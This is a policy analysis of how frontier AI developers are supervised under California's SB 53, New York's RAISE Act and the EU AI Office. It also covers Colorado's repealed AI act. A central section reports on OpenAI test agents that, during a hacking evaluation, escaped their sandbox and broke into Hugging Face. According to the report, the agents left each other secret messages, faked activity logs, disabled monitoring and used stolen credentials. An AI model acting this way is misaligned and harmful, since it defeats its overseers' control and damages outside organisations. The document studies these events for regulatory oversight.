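For the budget year that began in July 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed two positions and $618,000 for Cal OES's work under SB 53, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). The same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan for household pets in evacuations. Cal OES as a whole was to have 1,914 positions and $3 billion.

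The two positions were for setting up the channels through which companies and the public submit reports. The committee's description does not mention analysing those reports. The administration told the committee that, because of late amendments, the cost estimates made while the bill was going through did not include Cal OES's costs. The legislature therefore passed the act without an estimate of what this part of the supervision would cost.

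The attorney general's department was to get eight positions and $2.2 million in the first year, then $2.1 million a year. The California Legislature's analysis, *Senate Third Reading SB 53* (2025), describes these positions as attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries in the consumer protection section, with money for outside consultants. The department warned that it could not carry out the act without new funding. Its estimate included reviewing incident reports, but the final act gave that work to Cal OES, so the department's lawyers may have somewhat more time for investigations than they expected.

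The governor proposed these figures, which together come to ten positions and about $2.8 million. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both items open. None of the job descriptions requires the ability to design or rerun a test of a frontier model, so the consultants or a well-chosen analyst would have to provide that skill.

Cal OES has made at least one relevant hire, Michael Chen, who worked on *Trust but Verify* with Singer and colleagues while at Oxford. Two other contributors to the report have moved to developers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to Anthropic and Dean Ball to OpenAI. Few people understand both frontier models and California's law, and the state has to compete with the companies it supervises to hire them.

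#### Powers and enforcement so far

SB 53 does not let Cal OES test a model or demand the assessment behind a summary. If a summary is too vague to be useful, the agency can ask for more, but the company can refuse. The attorney general has stronger powers and has used them to subpoena OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The state then sued the company in November.

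Both steps followed incidents that were already in the news. Pho recounts that the state did not consider the attack on Hugging Face to meet SB 53's reporting threshold. On that reading, a company can have a serious near miss without having to report it to Cal OES. Late amendments had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. According to the California Legislature, the same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

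Cal OES's reliance on company reports has a weakness similar to that of complaint-led enforcement. DCWP waited for complaints from applicants who did not know about the tools. Companies do know about their incidents, but they decide, at least at first, whether an incident meets the definition. The quarterly summaries improve on New York City's system because they arrive without a complaint, but a vague summary may not give the reader a reason to look further.

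Supervision of the published documents also depends on volunteers. DCWP chose its 32 companies from lists that outsiders had compiled, and the first public allegation under SB 53 that a developer had broken its safety framework came from the Midas Project. Volunteers cannot check the internal-use summaries, which are confidential. The comptroller could expose DCWP's mistakes partly because the bias audits were public. If Cal OES overlooked a warning in an internal-use summary, only another official with access could discover it.

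#### What California plans

In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee developers. On 18 September 2026, he ordered state agencies to prepare new safety rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations came out in November.

The recommendations include baseline standards and independent testing, and would also let the state order a model shut down immediately in an emergency. The Governor of California also wants a wider duty to report incidents, and power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The legislature would have to enact these powers.

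The state would need many more people to use shutdown powers. Someone would have to judge within hours whether a model was dangerous enough to shut down, probably while its developer insisted that it was not. Keeping one qualified person on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 full-time employees working 40 hours each, before holidays or illness. That is more than twice the number of positions proposed for all of Cal OES's work under SB 53. A mistaken shutdown could also disrupt hospitals and businesses that rely on the model, so the state would need reliable technical advice both before and after it acted.

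### New York's office and its funding

The RAISE Act places its new office in the Department of Financial Services, which examines banks and insurers and charges those industries for the cost. Since 2017, the department's cybersecurity rules have required the companies it regulates to file a yearly statement about their compliance. Its staff therefore have experience comparing a company's documents with what the company does, experience that Cal OES mostly lacks. But they know banks and insurance better than they know frontier models.

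Large developers will pay for the office, so it need not compete with other public services for tax money. If it cost $10 million a year and eight developers split this equally, each would pay $1.25 million. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum to count as large. The office could afford a respectable technical staff without seriously burdening the companies.

Funding from so few companies has risks, because each will have a strong interest in how the office spends its money and a dispute with one could affect a sizeable share of its budget. However, the law requires developers to pay, so the office is more secure than an outside evaluator whose access depends on a developer's goodwill.

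The office has no enforcement record yet, and the act does not explicitly give it the power to test models. As in California, the officials who read the confidential documents will have to persuade the attorney general to act on what they find.

### The European AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest powers of the frontier supervisors, because the Commission can evaluate a model itself if the provider's documents are not enough to assess compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation and fine a provider that refuses access. California's attorney general can obtain a company's records of a test but has no procedure under SB 53 for running a new one.

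The office also has more people. In 2025 the Commission said it had more than 125 staff, including technical specialists, lawyers, economists and policy experts. Only some supervise frontier models, because the office also promotes European AI and helps carry out the rest of the AI Act. That year the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for the main systemic risks. A scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can alert the office to dangerous models.

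The European office's powers over model providers have applied for only four months, and it may reasonably start by asking questions instead of imposing fines. It also receives much longer documents than the American states do. A specialist needs far more time to check a full Model Report and its supporting evidence than a two-page summary, so the office's staffing advantage is smaller than it looks from staff numbers alone.

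| Supervisor | Staff and money | Documents | Tests of models | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCWP, New York City | Expanded in 2026, shared with all its other duties | Subpoena | May ask for demonstrations of hiring tools | Rare up to June 2025 |
| Cal OES | Two positions, $618,000 (proposed) | Receives reports and summaries; cannot demand more | None | Not its role |
| California attorney general | Eight positions, $2.2 million (proposed) | Subpoena | None under SB 53 | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI |
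| New York's new office | Large developers pay its costs | Can require further disclosures by rule | No stated power | Starts January 2027 |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | Can demand them | Can evaluate models or appoint experts | Powers date from August 2026 |

### Is a handful of developers easier to supervise?

DCWP deals with thousands of employers and cannot easily tell which ones use a covered tool. By contrast, only five of the companies that the Future of Life Institute graded had published safety frameworks, so California's ten proposed positions would amount to two per company. A supervisor with so few companies can learn their products, meet the same staff repeatedly, and notice when a report omits something the previous one included.

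Spot checks are also effective when there are few developers to check. Suppose a state had the power to obtain the files behind the quarterly summaries and checked one summary in four, chosen at random. A developer that sent a misleading summary every quarter would have a 1 − 0.75^4 = 68% chance of having at least one checked within a year. If a city agency checked 32 of 5,000 employers, each employer's chance of being checked would be under 1%.

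But officials who check a file also have to recognise the problem. DCWP found one problem where the comptroller's staff found 17. If state officials caught only one in 17 of the misleading summaries they checked, the developer's yearly risk of exposure would fall from 68% to about 6%. Having few developers to check therefore helps, but officials would lose most of that advantage if they could not recognise a misleading summary.

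Finding some of the mistakes in a frontier developer's documents takes no special expertise. A lawyer can notice that a framework omits a required topic, that a report appeared after the model's release, or that two sections contradict each other. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about the wording of a table. If DCWP's experience is a guide, a state that assigned someone to read the documents with a checklist would find problems that it now misses.

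Other claims are much harder to judge. To decide whether a developer tried hard enough to get a model's best performance on a cyberattack test, an official needs experience with such tests, and probably access to the model. The governor proposed two people for Cal OES to deal with every developer, while METR has six inside Anthropic alone.

Pay makes the problem worse. The attorney general's proposed budget is $275,000 per position, which also has to cover consultants and overheads. Senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. The appeal of public service can attract some people to state jobs, as Chen's move to Cal OES suggests, but states will rarely outbid developers. New York has a better chance of hiring these researchers than California because its office can pass its costs on to developers, provided civil-service rules let it pay enough.

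The largest imbalance between regulators and developers is in access to information. An official hired from a frontier developer arrives knowing that company's methods, but this knowledge soon goes out of date. The developer can see every test it ran, including the ones it abandoned, but the state sees only what the developer sends. Hiring a dozen excellent researchers for Cal OES would not solve this if they could read only a summary. California would get more from fewer experts with the right to demand the underlying files. The AI Office already has both the experts and that right.

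### Could outside auditors fill the gap?

Because the developer pays the auditors, they can supply skills that a state cannot afford. The Illinois audits should show whether a developer did what it promised in its framework, but not whether the framework is any good.

New York City has tried giving outside auditors part of a regulator's work. Local Law 144 required an independent auditor for every bias audit, but some of the potential violations the comptroller identified concerned the auditors' independence and the quality of their work. DCWP had let nearly all of the potential violations pass. A company that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer an undemanding one, so a competent public agency still has to check the auditors.

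California is preparing to oversee AI auditors under two laws that Governor Newsom signed in 2026. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) explains their main terms. Senate Bill 813 creates a class of state-approved auditors called Independent Verification Organizations, and the state must set the criteria for approving them by 1 May 2027. If someone sues a developer over harm from its AI, the developer can present an audit by one of these organizations as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Assembly Bill 1405 requires anyone who audits AI systems to register with the state from 2029 and sets standards for independence and reporting. Neither law requires developers to have an audit.

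The offer in SB 813 will probably attract the developers that expect to pass an audit. It could still be useful, since customers and insurers might come to distrust a company that never volunteers. But the companies that most need an audit can avoid one in California until the legislature acts on the November recommendations for mandatory independent oversight. In September, the governor ordered agencies to speed up both auditor laws.

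A registry can exclude an auditor with an obvious conflict of interest, but it cannot show whether a particular audit was careful. To find out, a state could copy the comptroller's method and repeat a sample of finished audits. With so few developers, repeating one or two audits a year would cover a large share of them, and auditors would know that their own work might be repeated.

The secrecy rules will make audits difficult to check. An Illinois auditor who is not allowed to take notes on the most sensitive documents will have few working papers for anyone to inspect later. A state that doubted the audit would have to examine the developer's files, and it would need the power to demand them and a specialist who could understand them.

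## What did the documents do when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a program that pursues a goal through many steps with little human direction. The agents were taking an internal test of hacking ability and went looking for the answers. SB 53 had been in effect for six months and OpenAI had published a safety framework, but the public did not learn of the attack from any document the act requires.

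### Who found the attack, and who disclosed it?

Brandon Pho reports for the San Francisco news site Mission Local that OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. Between June and July the agents gained internet access that OpenAI had not authorised, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it on its own and disclosed it on 16 July. Hugging Face also told the FBI.

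OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, were responsible. The company says it learned that it had lost control of them only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but affected no other customer-facing models, datasets or applications, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

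OpenAI published its own report on 26 August and let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate independently. The investigators could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. A safety framework must cover these topics, so the investigation could not establish whether OpenAI had followed its own. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but said little about OpenAI's failures as an organisation.

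### Why didn't California require a report?

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. Cal OES later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet, but a comparison with the facts makes three of the four parts easy to rule out:

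| Reportable event under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, such as an unsupervised cyberattack that does over $1 billion in damage | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no report of damage on that scale | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury | Loss of control, but no reported injury | No |
| Tampering with or theft of model weights that causes death or injury | No report of either | No |
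| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs during a hacking test | Arguable |

KQED reports that the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The act's text, though, excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI designed this test to measure hacking. It told the models to hack, but it did not tell them to leave the test environment or falsify records of their actions. The exclusion may therefore not apply.

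It is harder to judge whether the deception demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that the agents wanted answers to a test and did limited damage. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents evaded their developer's control and attacked another company, and that a similar failure with a more dangerous target could be much worse. Both arguments are reasonable, and SB 53 does not define how large an increase in risk must be to count as "material". The definition also applies only to frontier models, and outsiders cannot check whether these two models exceeded the computing threshold.

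Timing made the judgement harder. If OpenAI discovered the incident no later than 21 July, SB 53's 15-day deadline fell no later than 5 August. METR described the faked logs in late August, after Snow had spoken. But on 3 August a group of state attorneys general had already quoted press reports that an agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. Cal OES therefore had reason to ask about deception before the hearing, though OpenAI could have refused to answer.

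Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said it was well known when the act passed that none of the frontier companies met the incident thresholds. Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the attack.

According to California's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company has since told state investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. If Cal OES treated all of them as it treated the Hugging Face attack, its first yearly report could correctly list no critical safety incidents at OpenAI.

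### Would New York or the European Union have required one?

New York's RAISE Act was not yet in force. As amended in March 2026, it closely follows California's definition of an incident, so the attack would probably also have fallen outside it. The text that Governor Hochul originally signed was broader. It covered autonomous model behavior that no user had requested and critical failures of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was injured. OpenAI would have had a much weaker argument for not reporting the attack under that version.

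New York's new office could still narrow the gap by using its rule-making power to make developers describe near misses that do not meet the definition of a critical safety incident.

The European rules fit the attack best because a reportable event need not involve death or injury. The AI Act counts serious harm to property or critical infrastructure as a serious incident, and the Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, which signed the code, could have disputed whether this breach was serious enough to report, but the agents' access to another company's systems and customer data for more than two days is a strong argument that it was. It is less clear whether the duty covered the unreleased model, which OpenAI had not placed on the EU market.

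| Rule | Would the attack count? | Deadline if OpenAI knew on 21 July | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to Cal OES; arguably yes for deception | 5 August | In force |
| RAISE Act as amended | Probably the same as California | 24 July | Takes effect in 2027 |
| RAISE Act as first signed | Probably yes | 24 July | Replaced before it took effect |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably yes, at least for a model on the EU market | 26 July | Applied, but without enforcement powers until August |

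KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The AI Office may have been among them. European incident reports are confidential, so even if the European system had worked perfectly, the public could still have had to rely on Hugging Face and OpenAI for information.

KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but no equivalent public duty applied to the company whose models did the hacking. Other developers' silence is therefore weak evidence that they had no incidents. As of July, only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that models had escaped containment. Meta later disclosed an incident too, so it would have been unsafe to assume from its earlier silence that it had none.

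### What had OpenAI said about its tests?

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI had assured the public it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. According to the complaint, OpenAI described robust monitoring and secure "sandboxes", isolated environments meant to keep a model from affecting anything outside them.

OpenAI's later reports describe weaker safeguards. In August it acknowledged that experimental models had bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet and had compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. In early October it reported that agents used inside the company had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise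 as they become more capable.

These reports do not prove that the earlier assurances were false when OpenAI made them. A company can mistakenly believe that a test environment is secure. The complaint makes the more serious allegation that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. Whether OpenAI ignored the signs or missed them could matter a good deal in court, but the independent investigators had agreed not to look into that question.

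The GPT-5.3-Codex system card disclosed that OpenAI monitored internal use only after the fact, so a careful reader would have known that OpenAI's oversight was limited at the time, whatever the company said elsewhere. But the card covered an older model, and SB 53 did not require a public report on the unreleased model in the July test.

OpenAI's framework may not have helped either. It tied its safeguards against misalignment to "large-scale internal deployment", and OpenAI could argue that a test is not deployment. To measure its models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. A framework that requires its strongest protections only for deployment may therefore not cover tests like this one, when the model may be at its most dangerous.

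OpenAI's confidential internal-use summary to Cal OES for the second quarter of 2026 may have included the irregular activity that the company detected in May. In that case, Cal OES may have had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. If the summary left the activity out, OpenAI may have judged it too minor or never assessed it as a catastrophic risk. Nobody outside the company and the state can tell which of these happened.

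### Attorneys general turn to older laws

On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 states wrote to Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). None of these states had a frontier AI law like California's. The attorneys general argued that OpenAI may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, which let them act without first showing that the attack met a definition of catastrophic risk.

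They told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions by its models, its policies for safe testing, and any concerns or recommendations about test safeguards. The demand covered much of the evidence that SB 53 does not require a developer to keep. But it came after the attack, so it could not recover anything OpenAI had already discarded.

The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop internal tests that prompt models to attempt advanced cyberattacks until it showed that it could run them safely. Their concern was reasonable, since one of these tests had just harmed another company. But developers use such tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. If the halt were long, OpenAI could have less to put in its risk reports and might release a dangerous model without knowing what it could do.

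Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. All but Arizona and West Virginia had signed the August letter. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that the complaints share counsel and long identical passages, and that many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. The lawsuits mainly concern harm to ChatGPT users, especially children.

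#### California's case

California's suit, filed in San Francisco on 16 November, focuses on the test agents. Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 30 September. His office said it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with state law (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

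The suit names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls. It makes four allegations that bear directly on safety documents:

- **Misleading assurances.** OpenAI told customers and the public that it had adequate safeguards for testing, when it did not.
- **Broken policies.** It failed to follow its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models.
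- **Many more incidents.** It admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents, about a third.
- **Thin answers.** It responded to subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

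No court has ruled on these allegations, and the 80 alleged incidents may not all have been attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026) quotes a CNBC report that Bonta told reporters the incidents involved loss of control and access to outside networks and websites, but that OpenAI had not supplied the details his office needed to evaluate them. Some may have been trivial, and if the allegation about the subpoenas is true, the state still cannot tell how many were serious.

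This case suggests that legal powers alone may not get the government the information it needs. Unlike Cal OES, the attorney general could demand documents, yet his office says it received very little. A dispute over a subpoena can take months, and the company may train several new models in that time.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem by publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that act against the company's instructions or goals. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to. OpenAI has since supported strengthening SB 53.

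He is right that other developers have had similar problems. A suit by four advocacy groups against five developers, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police. But other developers' problems do not rebut the charge that OpenAI described its own safeguards inaccurately.

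#### Does the case rely on SB 53?

The complaint apparently makes no claim under SB 53. Its title page cites California's unfair competition law and its law on public nuisances, meaning interference with rights that a whole community shares. *Vinyas's Shortform* (2026), a summary by the pseudonymous LessWrong user Vinyas, lists the legal grounds and includes no SB 53 claim. The complaint accuses OpenAI of deceptive statements, unfair conduct and creating a public nuisance. It also counts the agents' use of impersonation and stolen or falsified credentials as deceptive acts by the company.

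Bonta left out SB 53, but he has not conceded that OpenAI complied with it. Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to prove that the attack was a critical safety incident, that the models exceeded the computing threshold, or that OpenAI's safety framework covered tests. California's unfair competition law also lacks SB 53's exemption for false statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. OpenAI may argue that the legislature intended SB 53, as the newer and more specific law, to govern statements about catastrophic risk.

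The unfair competition law's civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant is a poor guide to the financial risk, because a court has to decide what counts as one violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation and held both defendants liable, the total would be 80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted each misled customer instead, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million, again with both defendants liable.

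The state also wants OpenAI to repay money and give up profits from the alleged violations. Most importantly for safety, it wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, expects the case to move too slowly to have any effect unless the state asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies before trial. He has a point, because a final order might concern models and test environments that OpenAI no longer uses.

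### Published statements as promises

California's suit suggests that safety documents may matter most as promises that courts can enforce. American privacy policies gained much of their force the same way. The United States has no general federal privacy law, but the Federal Trade Commission treats a broken privacy promise as a deceptive practice, even if no law required the company to write a privacy policy. The commission brought its first internet privacy case in 1998, against the web host GeoCities, over what the company had told users about their personal information.

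The same could happen with safety documents. Anthropic kept its voluntary policy separate from the framework that SB 53 requires, but a state could still sue a company under deception law for telling customers that it follows a voluntary policy when it does not. Florida has already accused OpenAI of deceiving consumers by marketing ChatGPT as safe, according to EPIC, a privacy research group.

The comparison with privacy policies is limited because users can plausibly claim to have relied on a policy about their own data, whereas few customers read a safety framework. The attack on Hugging Face also did not depend on anyone relying on OpenAI's assurances. California partly addresses this with the nuisance claim, which treats the public and the owners of attacked systems as the victims. A court may accept that claim and reject the one about misleading statements. Until it rules, the idea that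 safety frameworks are enforceable promises remains an allegation.

Even an untested threat can affect how companies write. Consider two descriptions of the same test environment:

1. "We test our models in secure environments with continuous monitoring."
2. "The environment has no direct internet connection. Staff review the logs after each test, and we have not established whether a model could alter them."

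The second sentence is far more useful to an outside reader. It is also less likely to deceive, so the threat of a deception claim should encourage companies to write sentences like it instead of the first. But if a model later altered the logs and escaped, the second sentence would show that the company had known about the weakness. California makes this kind of argument when it calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

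The advocacy groups go further and draw much of their introduction from developers' own warnings. They quote Dario Amodei's view that there is about a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A lawyer who reads these complaints might advise a developer to remove its assurances and admissions and publish only what the law specifically requires, which can be very little under SB 53.

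Anthropic's warning to investors also suggests why developers will remain candid about some risks. American securities law can make a company liable for omitting an important risk from the documents it uses to sell shares, so Anthropic had a legal reason to include an alarming sentence even though opponents could quote it. But SB 53 gives a developer much weaker reasons to volunteer a specific weakness in its test environment.

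OpenAI's conduct in the autumn is mildly encouraging. It reported that agents could disable monitoring and published its finding that stronger models are harder to supervise, even though California was already investigating the company. The state then cited both disclosures in its complaint. OpenAI might reasonably conclude that publishing neither would have been safer, although Bonta also accuses it of hiding the extent of the problem.

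## Will the frontier duties last, when Colorado repealed its impact assessments?

Colorado's legislature created the duty for deployers to complete impact assessments in May 2024, postponed it in August 2025 and repealed it in May 2026, almost seven weeks before it would have begun. As a result, no deployer there ever had to decide how candid an assessment should be. Over roughly the same period, California, New York and Illinois imposed documentation duties on frontier developers. Whether those duties last depends partly on whether the causes of Colorado's repeal apply to them too.

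### How Colorado's act unravelled

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on 17 May 2024. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* recounts that he warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and soon formed a working group to propose changes. According to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), legislators tried and failed to amend the act in the regular session of 2025 and again in a special session that Polis had called partly for this purpose, agreeing only on a later start date.

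Industry opposed the act from the beginning. Levi and Ghaemmaghami report in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that critics called its requirements unworkable and said they would stifle innovation and fall hardest on smaller companies. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, attacked its "vague and amorphous mandates". The act exempted many firms with fewer than 50 employees from the impact assessment, but a company with 60 employees that bought one hiring tool would still have had to write an assessment every year.

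The federal government joined the opposition in December 2025, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order that criticised the Colorado act and told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. On 9 April 2026 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued Colorado. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment, equal protection, due process and the limits on a state's power to burden interstate trade, according to PPC Land (2026). In its complaint, xAI (2026) accused Colorado of forcing developers to conform to a "State-enforced orthodoxy". Two weeks later the Justice Department asked to join the case with its own equal protection claim. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* calls this the administration's first use of litigation to limit state regulation of AI.

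Colorado did little to defend the act in court. Attorney General Phil Weiser was already sceptical of it, according to the law firm Jenner & Block, and he joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking the court to suspend the deadlines. Later in April a magistrate judge ordered him not to investigate or penalise any violation until 14 days after the court ruled on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any law that replaced the act in that session. When Polis signed the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 14 May, no court had decided whether the original act was constitutional.

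Colorado repealed the act only 35 days after xAI filed its complaint. The lawsuit probably affected the timing, because legislators were facing a June start date for a law that nobody could enforce. But it doesn't fully explain the repeal, since Polis had wanted changes for two years and the legislature had already postponed the act before Trump signed his order. Both houses passed the replacement by overwhelming majorities.

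The act's defenders also had little evidence, because nobody had written an assessment under it and they couldn't point to a flawed system that an assessment had caught. Their opponents couldn't prove that compliance would cost too much either, but predictions that it would were enough for the governor, who already believed them.

### What Colorado put in its place

The new act removes the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, the risk management programme, the yearly impact assessment and the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must instead tell people when an automated tool will materially influence an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the deployer must explain the tool's role within 30 days. They can then correct inaccurate data and ask for a human to reconsider, as far as this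 is commercially reasonable. Vendors must give deployers documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations. Levi and Ghaemmaghami note that the act's definition of the technology avoids the term AI.

A rejected applicant may find these rights more useful than an assessment that stays in a company's files. But each rejected woman can receive an accurate explanation of her rejection without anyone noticing that the tool advances a smaller share of women than of men. The new act does not require the deployer to look for such a gap, as the old one would have.

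EPIC objects that the legislature removed important safety and testing requirements, exempted many likely users of these tools and left people unable to sue under the act. The law firm Goodwin is more favourable in *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act*, and points out that the new act drops an exemption for banks and applies to tools with a smaller influence on the decision. The act also divides liability for discrimination between vendor and deployer according to fault, and stops either from shifting its share to the other by contract. Goodwin therefore expects some companies to test their tools anyway, to show that they took reasonable care. That is plausible for a bank with a large legal department, but a company that doesn't expect to be sued lacks that reason to test.

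The lighter act has not ended the dispute. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. Colorado had offered only to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". EPIC complained in the same month that the draft rules would let deployers avoid responsibility. xAI's lawsuit was still open and enforcement still suspended in October, according to Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, describes a July federal proposal that still singled out the repealed act.

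### What the frontier bills gave up before they passed

Colorado passed a demanding law and then weakened it. California and New York weakened most of their frontier requirements before those requirements took effect.

State Senator Scott Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, passed the California legislature in 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) summarised it when Wiener returned with SB 53. The two differ most in what someone other than the developer could do:

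| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | Developer may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developer must follow its own framework |
| Outside check | Developer must hire an independent auditor | Developer reports how far it used outside evaluators |
| Unredacted records | Attorney general can request them | No routine access |
| Emergency shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the model down | No requirement |
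| Changes in scope | A new state board writes regulations | A state department advises the legislature |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

Under SB 1047, a developer that spent $200 million on computation to train a model could have faced a first penalty of $20 million if the model caused serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it covered large models even in harmless uses and might miss dangerous smaller ones. He then commissioned the expert report on which Wiener based SB 53.

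SB 53 lost more on its way through the legislature. One version required independent audits from 2030 and let the attorney general adjust which developers the bill covered. Legislators removed both provisions, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

New York followed a similar course. The RAISE bill that its legislature passed in June 2025 required reasonable safeguards and barred developers from releasing models with unreasonable catastrophic risks, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). The bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an early version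 also required outside evaluations, which legislators dropped because of fierce opposition.

These cuts explain many of the weaknesses in the frontier duties. Anyone who tries to restore the auditor, the board or access to unredacted records will face objections that have succeeded before.

### Why did the frontier laws pass?

Four explanations seem plausible: the frontier laws cover few companies, require little that the companies were not already doing, had support from some developers, and address a harm the parties disagree about less. Comparing the bills that passed with those that failed helps to distinguish between these explanations.

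| | Colorado's 2024 act | SB 1047 | SB 53 | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Many | Few | Few | Few |
| Existing practice | New to many deployers | Went well beyond it | Close to it | Close, except for the audit |
| Developers' positions | xAI sued | OpenAI opposed it | Anthropic supported it | OpenAI supported it |
| Main harm | Discrimination | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
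| Result | Repealed before it started | Vetoed | In force | Signed; starts in 2027 |

#### Few companies

The number of companies covered matters because any business that hires or lends could imagine having to write a Colorado assessment. Opponents of SB 53 made a similar argument. Collin McCune of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the law could squeeze out startups and lead to 50 different sets of state rules (Fortune, 2025). But SB 53's revenue test exempts startups from its heavier duties, which gives legislators a simple answer to his warning about startups.

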